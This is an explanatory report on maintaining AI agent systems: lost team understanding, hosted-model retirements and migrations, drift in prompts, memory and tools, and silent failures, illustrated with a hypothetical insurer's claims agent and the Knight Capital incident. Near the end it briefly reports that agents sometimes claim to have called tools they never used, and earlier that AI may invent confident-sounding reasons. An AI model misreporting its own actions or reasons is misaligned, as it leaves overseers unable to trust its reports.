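Practitioners' accounts cover longer periods but are weaker evidence. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners. In these accounts, gaps in understanding build up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and teams discover them when something breaks or needs changing. One writer describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. Others say that engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. The review doesn't estimate how common any of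 this is. It also isn't independent support for Storey's theory, because she co-wrote the review and many of the accounts respond to one of her blog posts.

### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

Companies have always run large systems that no one person fully understands. Storey acknowledges this, citing 1988 field research by Curtis and colleagues. She says a team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely, and that this understanding can be spread across many people. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly say that trouble starts when nobody on the team can fill the gaps in a colleague's knowledge.

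Spreading knowledge in this way works well until people leave. Suppose an agent system has 40 parts and a team of five, and each person understands 16 of the parts. If the team assigns four parts to each of the ten possible pairs of people, two people understand every part. If three of the five then leave, nobody remaining understands 12 of the parts. If each person instead knew a random 16, about three parts would have nobody who understood them from the start, and about 14 would after the departures. So a team in which nobody ever understood the whole system can still suddenly lose much of its understanding.

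A team can reasonably trust work it doesn't understand as long as it can ask someone who does. Storey also reports a stronger version of the objection, that people often don't need to understand the details at all, just as managers have always had to trust their staff. But managers can usually ask their staff what they did and why. The insurer can't ask its former engineer, and a coding agent's reasoning is lost when its session ends unless somebody saved it.

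### AI as a reader of old code

AI might now be able to take the missing expert's place. A model can read a large program in minutes, trace what calls what and describe it in plain English. The essay *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, argues that a program contains traces of its builders' theory, and that language models are unusually good at following those traces despite lacking the theory itself. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports that software researchers and practitioners at two meetings in 2026 discussed how developers increasingly use AI to recover the intent behind a design. This could make it much easier to understand an old system, especially how it works.

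AI is less help in explaining why the system works that way. The engineer might have written the shed rule because of the pricing fault, but a run of fraudulent claims, a change in the policy terms or a complaint from the finance department could have led her to write the same line. If the reason was the pricing fault and somebody has since fixed the tool, the line should go, but if it was the policy terms, it should stay. Even a very capable reader can't tell the reason from the line alone, because the line doesn't record it.

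A better model therefore helps only if it has more to read. Old emails, support tickets and saved versions of the prompt might contain the reason, and AI can search thousands of them cheaply. The insurer should ask it to cite the record that gives the reason and treat any answer without one as a guess, since one of the accounts that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason" for a decision.

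Knowing the original reason for a decision can help a team see what to check before reversing it. Some practitioners think the reason rarely matters, because a team can work out what it needs now. They are partly right, since an underwriter could decide today whether the insurer should cover sheds without knowing what anybody thought in 2024. But the underwriter wouldn't know to check the pricing tool, and might restore the overpayments along with the cover.

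AI-written explanations can also make a team think it understands more than it does. Storey warns against using AI to produce documentation that nobody has thought through, because having the documentation hides the team's lack of understanding. A safer approach is to have a team member predict what a change will do, make the change in a test copy and compare the result with the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation hasn't given that person a good enough understanding, even if everything in it is true.

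Recording reasons in the first place would take less work. The engineer could have written "added because the estimate tool overprices sheds" in a file beside the prompt, rather than in the prompt itself, where the model would read it and might behave differently. Industry participants at the meetings that Roychoudhury and colleagues describe said they were giving more importance to keeping specifications, prompts and records of agents' actions alongside the code. These help most when they include reasons, because even a complete log of an agent's actions can omit why anyone wanted them.

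### How far testing can stand in for understanding

A team that struggles to maintain its understanding of a system could rely on tests instead. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect tests and precise specifications to become the main basis for trusting software, since developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny. Tests remain available when people leave or forget how the system works, and anyone can run them. They are also the insurer's best practical option for dealing with model opacity.

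Tests are a weaker substitute for design knowledge. Somebody has to know the right answer before a test can check for it, which can be difficult even for experts. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (Ernst, Awon and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in scientific programs, which often calculate results nobody knows in advance. In one case, nobody noticed for years that a data-analysis program had swapped two columns of data. Undetected software errors led to the retraction of five prominent papers in 2006. The insurer's policy look-up is easy to test because the right answer is in the policy database. The right payment for a half-ruined kitchen floor is a matter of judgement, so a test of it is reliable only if the claims handler who set the expected figure judged well.

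Tests of behaviour can also miss damage to a design. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all give the correct result, though some fit the design and others are clumsy patches. If the insurer decided to refuse claims for caravans, one programmer might add caravans to the list of exclusions that the policy look-up already uses, and another might add a line to the prompt. Both versions would pass the same tests, but the second would leave exclusions in two places, and the next person to change them might update only one.

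So testing can replace a good deal of knowledge about how a component works, provided somebody still knows what it should do. Roychoudhury and colleagues similarly expect AI to write more of the specifications and engineers to judge whether these capture what users want. At the insurer, the person who knows what the component should do may be an experienced claims handler who has never read the code. If she leaves as well, the team can still run all the tests, but it will have nobody to ask when a customer's expectation conflicts with a test.

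## Lock-in and the retirement of hosted models

Lock-in means keeping a component although a better one exists, because replacing it would cost too much. It can affect even a team that has good tests and somebody who knows what the agent should do. Suppose a newer model would save the insurer £300 a month, but moving to it would take £6,000 of staff time. The move would pay for itself after 20 months, but the newer model might be retired before then, so the insurer keeps the old one. Microsoft, which rents out models from many companies through its Foundry service, normally retires them 18 months after launch.

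The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw it even if the insurer would rather keep it. The insurer then has to spend the £6,000 by the supplier's deadline, whether or not the move is worthwhile.

### Why replacing a working part costs so much

Behavioural dependence arises when people rely on what a component happens to do, as well as on what anyone promised it would do. Suppose the insurer's model has always put the payment on the last line of a claim summary, although nothing in the prompt asks for that. The analyst in finance, an undeclared consumer, has built a spreadsheet that reads the last line. A new model that put the payment first would follow the prompt equally well but break the forecast.

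People can also depend on a model's style. OpenAI (2026) said that, after withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its style. On OpenAI's community forum, one developer asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "genuine behavioral replacement". Another worried that losing an image model would change the look of a game. These complaints show that this dependence exists, but not how common it is.

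The risk grows quickly when many things depend on one component. Suppose 20 programs and reports use the agent's summaries, and a new model has a 5% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one breaks is 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the team would have to cut the risk for each program or report to about 1 in 390. It can do this only for the ones it knows about. If it makes 15 of them completely safe but doesn't know about the other five, the chance of a breakage is still 23%.

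Real breakages probably cluster, since several programs might read the same line of a summary. If all 20 programs always broke together, the chance of any breakage would be only 5%, but all 20 would break on the same day. The average number of breakages is one whether or not they are independent, so independence matters less for the total damage than for how often the team faces an unexpected breakage.

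Finding the breakages in advance takes an evaluation set, which many teams lack. For those teams, the first migration includes writing down what the old component did. Even with an evaluation set, an overall score can miss breakages. If the old and new models each settle 96 of 100 test claims correctly, the new one may still fail on four claims that the old one got right.

The team that does this work often isn't the one that benefits. If the insurer's IT department moves every agent to a cheaper model, the saving appears in its own budget, while the claims staff spend weeks checking letters and payments. The same thing happens between companies. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its customers have to test the replacements. Some customers pass part of the work on to their own users. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make,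 a platform for building automated workflows, that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. The users had to find and change those workflows themselves.

### Tursio's two migrations

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, dealt with two model retirements in quick succession. Tursio's product turns plain-English questions into database queries, making an average of 33 language model calls per question. The company built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that GPT-4-32k would shut down a year later, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice for that model too, so Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

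The old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even these small drops broke the automatic checks that Tursio runs on its software. Rare errors also matter more when one question needs so many calls. If each of 33 calls had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, about 3% of questions would run into an error.

Many of the failures involved things the old prompts hadn't spelled out. When a question contained "over time", GPT-4.1 tended to leave out the instruction to sort the results unless the prompt asked for it. Both newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't process. GPT-4.1 did worse with prompts that left a lot unsaid because, as OpenAI had warned in its guide to the model, it follows instructions more closely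 and infers unstated rules less.

Tursio's engineers built a set of 110 questions from customers' real workloads, at three levels of difficulty. They run the set on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run their older regression tests, and if any of those fail, they add questions to the set and start again. The prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 passed all the tests with them. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say the method cuts this to a couple of weeks.

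The case shows that a careful team can recover what it lost, at least as measured by its tests. It is weaker evidence of how much work that takes, because the company wrote the account itself and gives no staff hours. The 100% score also partly reflects the method, because the engineers keep rewriting prompts until the tests pass. The drop from months to weeks is plausible because the team can reuse the 110 questions. It may still have to rewrite the prompts, because a page of rules written for GPT-4.1 might work no better with its successor than the short prompts did with GPT-4.1.

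### When the supplier sets the end date

Lock-in normally keeps an old component running for too long. The insurer could run an open-weight model on its own server for as long as the hardware lasted, but a hosted model stops on its shutdown date even if customers still need it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirement to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. Anthropic also acknowledges that retirement has downsides for users who value a particular model. It stores the weights of retired models, but storing them doesn't keep a customer's agent running.

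A retirement deadline can help a team by ending years of postponement, but it is harder to defend when the customer has no suitable replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a thread on a Google forum, the developer of a family wellness app explained that its data processing had to stay in Canada. The recommended replacements appeared to run only on global, American and European endpoints. Better testing would not have helped the developer migrate without a model that met the Canadian requirement.

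Customers who have fine-tuned a model, by training it further on their own examples, face a similar problem. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they came from. From 6 January 2027, it will also stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform. GPT-4o shuts down eight days later. A customer who waits until then to replace a fine-tuned GPT-4o won't be able to repeat the training on a newer model through that platform, and will need to get the same behaviour from a prompt or go elsewhere.

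### Pinned models, aliases and rerouting

A pinned model is a fixed version that the customer requests by its exact name. An alias, such as Google's gemini-flash-latest, is a name whose model may change. With automatic rerouting, the customer requests one model and the supplier sends the request to another.

| Arrangement | What happens when the supplier replaces the model | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
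| Pinned model | Nothing changes until the shutdown date, when requests fail | The agent stops |
| Alias | The same name starts calling a newer model | Behaviour changes without any edit by the customer |
| Automatic rerouting | Requests for the old model go to its replacement | Behaviour, price or accepted settings change although the customer named a version |

According to Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to gemini-3-flash-preview in January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash in May. An insurer that used the alias would have run its claims agent on a preview model for about four months. OpenAI and Microsoft advise against using preview models for important production work.

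A model's short name may keep pointing to one dated version instead of moving to newer ones. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether it would be safe to replace gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 with gpt-5-mini. Someone replied that the short name pointed to the dated model. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026, so switching names would not have avoided it.

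Rerouting can happen soon after a model's release. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, 56 days later, it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who had spent six weeks testing version 3.7 could have used it for only about two weeks afterwards. Rerouted programs may also stop working. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, at the newer model's prices. The newer model has different rules for calling tools and no longer accepts some of the old settings.

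For many deployments, Microsoft lets customers choose whether to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, only when the current version retires, or never. A deployment set never to upgrade stops working when its version retires. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Before then, GPT-5.1 hadn't been available as a standard deployment in any region, so customers could have tested it only under another deployment type, which for some would have meant processing data outside their region.

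For the insurer's claims agent, a pinned model with automatic upgrades turned off is the better choice, provided somebody is watching the shutdown date. A failed request delays a claim, and a clerk can take over, but after a model change the agent might pay the wrong amount on hundreds of claims before anybody notices. Automatic upgrades are better for a tool that suggests newsletter headlines, because a person sees every suggestion and an outage would be a greater nuisance than a change of style.

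### How much notice customers get

Under new terms in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026 get six months' notice before retirement, but some get 45 days. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* page listed only the earliest possible shutdown dates, with exact dates to be announced in advance.

| Supplier | Notice for standard models | Exceptions | On the last day |
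|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None listed for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 3 months for specialised and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Google | No fixed minimum listed | Previews have had as little as 11 days | Requests fail or go to another model |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; retirement date set at launch | 30 days for previews | Upgrade or failure, depending on the deployment |
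| AWS (new models) | 6 months for most | 45 days for some | Requests fail |

OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire models with less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons. A provider may also give less than its stated minimum notice without citing such a reason. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. The three months' notice was half the minimum in its policy for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no explanation in its list of retirements.

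Shutdown dates can also move in either direction. In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September it announced that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated 2.5 Pro, with rerouting to begin 29 days later. A team that stopped preparing in September would have lost six weeks. Users also reported, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, that requests for that model had begun to fail before its listed shutdown date.

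A model's retirement date depends on which provider hosts it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from standard deployments more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date for it. On Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it. An insurer that used such a model only for flood claims might therefore lose access between floods.

Some suppliers sell extended access to older models. On Bedrock, AWS offers it after a model has had legacy status for at least three months, and the model's provider sets the price. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI may also offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown in some cases. These arrangements can allow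 more time for a migration, but the supplier still decides whether to offer them and at what price.

The format of requests can change even when a model is pinned. Many programs set "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and programs that upgrade to this version and still send the setting get an error. Hosted agents can change even more. On 17 September 2026, Google replaced a preview version of its Antigravity agent and gave customers 18 days before the old one shut down. Customers who read only the agent's final text had to change one name. Those who ran its tools on their own machines had to adapt to new tool names, new parameters and a different way of editing files.

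### What happened to applications when models retired

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) looked for evidence of these migrations by searching GitHub for commits whose messages combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories, dated from 2024 to September 2026.

Kim then matched the commits to retirement dates on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's pages. Each commit message had to name the retired model and contain a verb such as "replace" or "upgrade". A filter removed commits that moved an application onto the retired model. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down.

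Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed closely on most questions. They judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The rest included commits that updated lists of models or merely mentioned a model's name. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so the uncorrected share of late migrations, 72%, was too low.

In a simplified example of the correction, 72 of 100 matched commits came after the shutdown and 28 came before it. If 75% of the late commits and 43% of the early ones are genuine migrations, 54 late and 12 early migrations remain, so 82% are late. Kim applied separate rates to each supplier and also got 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. Half of the migrations in the uncorrected data came more than 39 days after the shutdown.

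The paper's abstract overstates the case by describing these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the two researchers classed 40% as production repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14% as catalogue cleanup. Some of the applications may not have been in use. If the 40% holds for the whole data set, about a third of all migrations were late repairs. That could be an underestimate, because a programmer may fix a failure without describing it.

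In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure from its users. Some returned an empty result or an apologetic chat message, and one program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

#### Longer notice

Late migration was most common where notice was shortest. After correction, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Only 13% of migrations away from OpenAI's Assistants API were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing this assistant-building service on 26 August 2026.

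That 13% is probably too low. Kim's search ended in September, so late migrations from the Assistants API had at most about five weeks to appear. In the whole study, only 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share would eventually reach roughly 36%, still far below the 79% to 98% for retirements with 60 to 114 days' notice.

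The Assistants API may also differ because leaving it means rewriting code, not just changing a name, which may push teams to plan ahead. Without it, the link between longer notice and fewer late migrations is much less clear. Across the five retirements with roughly six to eight months' notice, the share of migrations that were late ranged from 59% to 97%. Kim estimates from a regression that the odds of a late migration fall by about 61% each time the notice period doubles. The regression uses more than 2,000 commits, but all commits for the same retirement share the same notice period. When Kim compared 13 retirements directly, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). A firm year's notice probably helps a good deal, but the evidence that six months' notice is better than two is weak.

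#### The size of the change

Most migrations were tiny, but they grew with the complexity of the application.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Late, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches documents to inform the model | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

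The two middle figures and the last one are uncertain. Among the migrations that the researchers checked by hand, the median for prompt-only applications was 7 lines, close to the overall result, but the medians for the other three types ranged from 224 to 411 lines. A typical agent migration may therefore be several times larger than 63 lines, and the gap between agents and fine-tuned models may be much smaller than in the overall figures.

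Counting lines of code also misses most of the work that took Tursio two months. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 8% of the commits changed a prompt. Many teams seem to have replaced the model's name without testing the new model. That may be fine for a toy application, but the insurer would be sending real claims through a model that nobody had tried on them.

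Kim found that 94% of the migrations changed source code, and concluded that these applications had the model's name written into the code. The method overstates this share, because a team that keeps the name in a server setting can change models without leaving a commit. Such teams are probably better prepared than most, so missing them also makes migrations look later than they are.

Common advice is to send all calls through an abstraction layer, which lets a team change models in one place. Only 3% of the migrations occurred in applications that already had one, and 70% of those were late, about the same as the rest. The median number of lines added was 20 with a layer and 8 without, which doesn't support Kim's claim that the layer made the fix smaller. Applications with a layer are probably more complicated to begin with, so a fair test would compare similar applications.

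#### Who leaves and who learns

Only 8% of migrations that named the new model went to a different company, and another 16% added a second supplier. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it, since customers may have stayed because they liked the successor. Customers who reported a breakage were no more likely to leave, so, at least with this group, suppliers have little commercial reason to avoid retiring models at short notice.

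Experience didn't clearly reduce late migrations either. In 85 repositories that had gone through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards. With so few repositories, the true late share could have risen or fallen by as much as 13 percentage points. The later fixes did come sooner, a median of 22 days after the shutdown instead of 45.

The study couldn't count applications that never migrated. Some people will have abandoned theirs, and others may still be running programs that fail on every request. Including them would make the results worse. The study also leaves out private company code, and its search returned only the first few hundred commits for busy periods. A repository's popularity made no difference to how late its migrations were, but even a popular open-source project differs from a business with paid staff and customers,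 such as an insurer. The 82% figure is better read as a warning about public projects than as a forecast for a particular company.

Some of these late migrations should be easy to prevent. Suppliers send warnings by email, but several programmers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only when requests began to fail. At the insurer, the warning might go to the engineer who left in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft now publish machine-readable shutdown dates. A short daily script could compare those dates with a list of the models the insurer uses and alert the whole team, though somebody would need to keep the list complete.

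### Whether AI makes replacement cheap

AI coding tools could weaken lock-in by making rewrites much less work. In Kim's data, 43% of the matched commits already credited an AI assistant as a co-author. OpenAI offers a skill for Codex that moves a project to the recommended model. Tripathi and colleagues suggest giving a model the failed prompt and the supplier's guide and asking it to rewrite the prompt, which would automate much of Tursio's cycle.

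Making code easier to rewrite would do little to prevent late migrations. The typical prompt-only application needed only six new lines, yet most of those migrations were still late. The delays are more likely to happen because people don't know about the deadline or have other priorities. AI could help by tracking deadlines and preparing the changes in advance, but somebody has to set that up and approve the result.

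For larger migrations, the time AI saves depends on how much of the work is rewriting. Suppose the insurer needs 40 days to move its claims agent, with 10 spent rewriting prompts and code and 30 spent finding out who depends on the agent and checking the new behaviour. If AI cuts the rewriting to one day, the migration still takes 31 days. The rewritten parts may also need more checking, given the mistakes that agents made when updating skills in *Repo2Skill-Evo*.

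AI can also reduce the work of checking, if the old component still works. The insurer could run last month's 2,000 claims through both models in a test copy, with the payment tool disconnected, and have a program list the claims where the payments differed. If 5% differed, a claims handler would have 100 cases to judge, which would take about a day at five minutes each. The team should also run the old model twice on the same claims, since some payments would differ even if the model didn't change. These comparisons wouldn't find every undeclared consumer.

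Hosted models differ most from ordinary software in that customers can't keep a copy to run after the shutdown date. A programmer who rewrites an old program usually can, and can run it to check what it did. A customer who starts migrating after the shutdown has no way to run the old model for comparison. The insurer should therefore save the old model's outputs on a representative set of claims before the shutdown, even if it has no immediate plans to migrate. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's community forum was looking for archived outputs from an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

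## How an unmaintained agent system fails in operation

The insurer's agent can fail long before its model's shutdown date, even if nobody edits it. Its prompt and stored notes describe the business as it was when somebody wrote them, while prices, policies and connected software keep changing. This growing mismatch between a system and the conditions it was built for is called drift. Sometimes drift stops an agent, and people notice. It can also cause a silent failure, in which the agent keeps running and produces wrong results that look normal.

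### The world changes but the prompt and memory don't

Suppose the insurer raises the excess on burst-pipe claims (the part of each loss that the customer pays) from £250 to £350, but the prompt still gives £250. The model subtracts £250, the payment tool accepts the amount, and the customer receives £100 too much. If 300 of the month's 2,000 claims involve burst pipes, the insurer loses £30,000 that month even though no request fails. Underpaid customers will probably complain, but few people complain about being overpaid, so overpayment errors are likely to last longer.

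Research on ageing models began with simpler systems that predict numbers. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They repeatedly trained each model on a year of data and tested it on data from a random later date. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, although the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model stayed accurate throughout. Because both models received the same data, monitoring it for changes would not have shown which one was about to deteriorate.

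The 91% figure doesn't apply to agents, because those models forecast numbers from past patterns, whereas the claims agent mostly applies written rules to a customer's letter. A written rule goes out of date on the day somebody changes the policy, so this kind of drift should be easier to prevent. But the person who changes the excess has to know that the prompt contains a copy of it. It would be safer for the agent to get the excess from the policy look-up every time.

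Memory is harder to keep current, because adding a new fact doesn't remove the old one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with facts that had changed over the years, such as which team an athlete played for. The memory store held every version, and each question was about the current one. Ordinary similarity search, which ranks notes by how closely they match the question, put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The old and new notes both name the athlete, so they match about equally well.

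Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But for 97% of the questions, the top five results still included an outdated version alongside the current one. The model that writes the answer receives both, and one of the two models Murshed tested in this role did worse with the re-sorted results than with the original order.

Overwriting the old note avoids the problem if the system recognises that both notes are about the same fact. A method that looked for the subject's full name ranked the current version first for 97% of questions when every note used that name. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, it did so for only 17%. The insurer's notes might well refer to the same customer by her full name in one place and as "the policyholder" in another.

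Dates can mislead a model too. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models by giving them an outdated note together with the current value from an authoritative source. The largest model ignored the note when it was plainly old, but followed it in up to 100% of cases when changes to the note, mainly a later date, made it look more convincing. Dating the note one day after the current value produced most of the effect.

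This could happen by accident at the insurer. The agent saves a summary after each claim, and if it copies a customer's old address into today's summary, that address gets today's date. Larger models may do better than those in the experiment, but sorting notes by date wouldn't help with this error.

An agent's memory can become outdated when a customer implies a change without stating it. A customer whose notes say she lives in the insured house might ask for her letters to go to her new flat. The house may now be empty, which could affect her cover, but she hasn't said so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with unstated changes like this one. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When the earlier and later remarks concerned the same fact, it recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked about it directly.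 When a request assumed the old fact was still true, it challenged the assumption in only 30% of cases. Customers' letters often contain such assumptions, so a direct question about a stored fact is probably too easy a test of the agent's memory.

### A connected tool changes

A change in a tool's format usually causes a visible failure. If the policy look-up starts requiring "policy_number" instead of "policy_id", it can reject the agent's old request with an error.

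Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, simulated changes like this in two sets of tasks. They renamed inputs, added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions and added similar tools to the list, without changing what the original tools did. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, then failed 22 tasks it had previously solved in the set of 300 and 45 in the set of 200. A validator, a program that compares each call with the tool's current definition, could detect 65 of these 67 failures. When the model was given the validator's error report and tried again, it recovered from 52 of them.

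The extra tools caused most of the damage, which is another reason to disconnect unused tools. Old instructions can also build up outside the tool list. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that an agent's stored records of successful tool calls become invalid when the interface changes, and that few systems track which version a record belongs to.

A change in the meaning of a tool's output is harder to detect. Suppose the damage-estimate tool used to include 20% VAT and now leaves it out. It returns £1,000 for a repair that costs £1,200, and the agent pays £200 too little. The request is valid and the answer is a number in the right field, so a validator does not detect the error.

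Changes like this happen in ordinary software. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built 73 repair tasks from 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. One of these changes makes a program's sums slightly more accurate, so new totals no longer match those already in a ledger. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen after reading the release note, cut this to 6.5%.

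These percentages depend on which wrong repairs the researchers included. In a later stage, about 17% of mistakes designed to look right on typical inputs still passed the improved check. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 52% to 11% for one open-weight model. For GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model that made few mistakes, the share fell only from 71% to 48%. Even so, one well-chosen test can be far more useful than many routine ones. The insurer can write that test only if somebody reads the release notes, and probably nobody is assigned to do that on an unmaintained system.

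### An error turns into a plausible answer

Programmers often write code that catches errors so that one failed request doesn't crash the program. Suppose the insurer's engineer made the connecting code return an empty list whenever the policy database failed to respond. The agent looks up which exclusions apply to a claim, the database times out, and the model receives an empty list. It treats the policy as having no exclusions and approves the claim. The log records both the look-up and the payment as successful.

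The original error was easy to detect, but the code replaced it with something that looked like an answer. The same failure occurred in the program that labelled every dog a golden retriever after its model shut down.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice strange results that an ordinary program would miss. The test covered six models and 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In most of the 1,920 trials, the test software was set to introduce one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

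Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. If the same share of the wrong-value trials would have drawn a false alarm anyway, agents noticed the wrong value in only about 44% of the rest.

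Instructing agents to check every tool result made no significant difference, although Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models. Using reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, didn't help either. They detected 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. An agent's owner therefore shouldn't count on the agent to check its own tools.

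Ordinary code can do some of this checking, such as stopping any claim where the policy look-up returns nothing or the estimate is far outside the range for similar repairs. A team can also deliberately introduce faults in a test copy, using a list such as the one in *AgentCheck* (2026), which includes outdated values, empty results and conflicting answers from two tools. However, agents sometimes claim to have used a tool they never called, a behaviour that *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures. There is then no result to check, so the payment tool should require proof that the look-up took place.

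### A dormant part comes back into use

On 1 August 2012, code that the American stockbroker Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier began trading again. Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

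Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was filled.

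In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

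When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it didn't register when customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

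Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit.

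Knight's loss required the untested edit in 2005, the reused flag, the missed server and the lack of an automatic stop, as well as the leftover code. The system failed during an upgrade intended to remove the old code, so it had not simply been left alone. But if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the missed server could not have run it.

The insurer's agent could start using an old component again more easily, because the model chooses among all the tools on its list. Suppose the rejected damage-estimate tool is still connected and uses prices from 2024. If the main tool fails, the model may try the rejected one without anyone changing a setting. The resulting payments would look normal but be too low.

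A fault that repeats payments would be closer to Knight's. The agent can't release more than £2,000 at a time, but that limit doesn't cap the total. One wrong payment of £2,000 every ten seconds would cost £540,000 in 45 minutes. A daily limit in the payment tool would stop the payments even if nobody understood the cause.

### The agent stops and nobody can take over

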